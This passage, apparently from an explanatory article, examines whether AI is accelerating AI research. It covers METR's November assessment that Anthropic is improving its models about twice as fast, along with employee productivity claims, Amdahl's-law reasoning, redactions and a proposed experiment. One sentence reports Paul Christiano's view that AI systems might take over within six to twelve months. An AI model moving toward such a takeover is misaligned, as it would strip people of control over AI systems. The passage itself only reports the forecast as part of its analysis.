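The second row falls within Naam's range, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. The third row uses another published estimate they list, which covers all of model development and not just the first stage of training, and this puts the loop above the threshold. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it can't yet establish whether the loop is above or below 1. Two of the researchers behind it say much the same in a July note for METR (2026), calling the calibration "very loose" and saying they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

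### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence came out in November. From August to October, staff of METR, where Cunningham works, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

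In the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

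METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast. This is compatible with the statement in Anthropic's system card that AI has not caused a sustained doubling. METR also calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the August risk report, so the public phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate but not very informative.

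Employees' own estimates are much higher. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such estimates are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and pointed to research showing that people find it hard to judge their own gains.

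But even if employees are right about a twelvefold gain in their own work, the overall pace of research might only double. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if AI sped up about 55 per cent of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2 to 2.2 times. For research to accelerate much further, AI would have to take over more of the steps. METR heard that most of the benefit still comes from AI assisting people, but saw signs that AI working alone will soon contribute more.

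METR found no significant bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that was likely to prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

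Many forecasters moved their predictions earlier after the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz writes that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. These judgments are informed, but they rest largely on the same report, so they aren't independent evidence that it is right.

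### What would settle it

People who expect an explosion can now point to a measured acceleration that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain. This weakens one of Naam's arguments from September, that there was no sign of faster progress, because METR's data include models that Anthropic has not released. They can also argue that researchers have long underestimated how quickly AI takes over a type of work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI research is like mathematics, where in about three years models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems. He argues that both fields contain many results within reach of anyone persistent enough to try everything.

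Sceptics can accept METR's figure and still deny that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic now uses far more AI in its research than it did in 2024, and such an increase can speed up research once without making it accelerate again. Most of the measured gains are also on tasks that a computer can score. Models might become very good at these while improving slowly at choosing research questions, which is where the agents in Kirgis's study may have needed the most help. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, since each gain has taken more resources than the last.

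An experiment based on the model could separate the two views. A laboratory could give several successive models the same chips, staff and budget for running agents, and measure how long each takes to double the efficiency of a standard training run. If *k* is 0.5, each doubling will take 41 per cent longer than the last, and if *k* is 1.5 it will take 29 per cent less time. A cheaper version would assign researchers at random to older and newer models and check whether each index point makes them at least 15 per cent more productive. The work should include unpublished questions, with experts in the field judging the answers. Otherwise the laboratory could mistake faster optimisation for better research.

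Anthropic's pace over the next year will be a rougher test. If it stays at about twice the old rate while the models keep improving, the acceleration was probably a one-time speedup. If the pace doubles again without faster growth in chips, staff or spending on agents, it will be much harder to argue that *k* is below 1.
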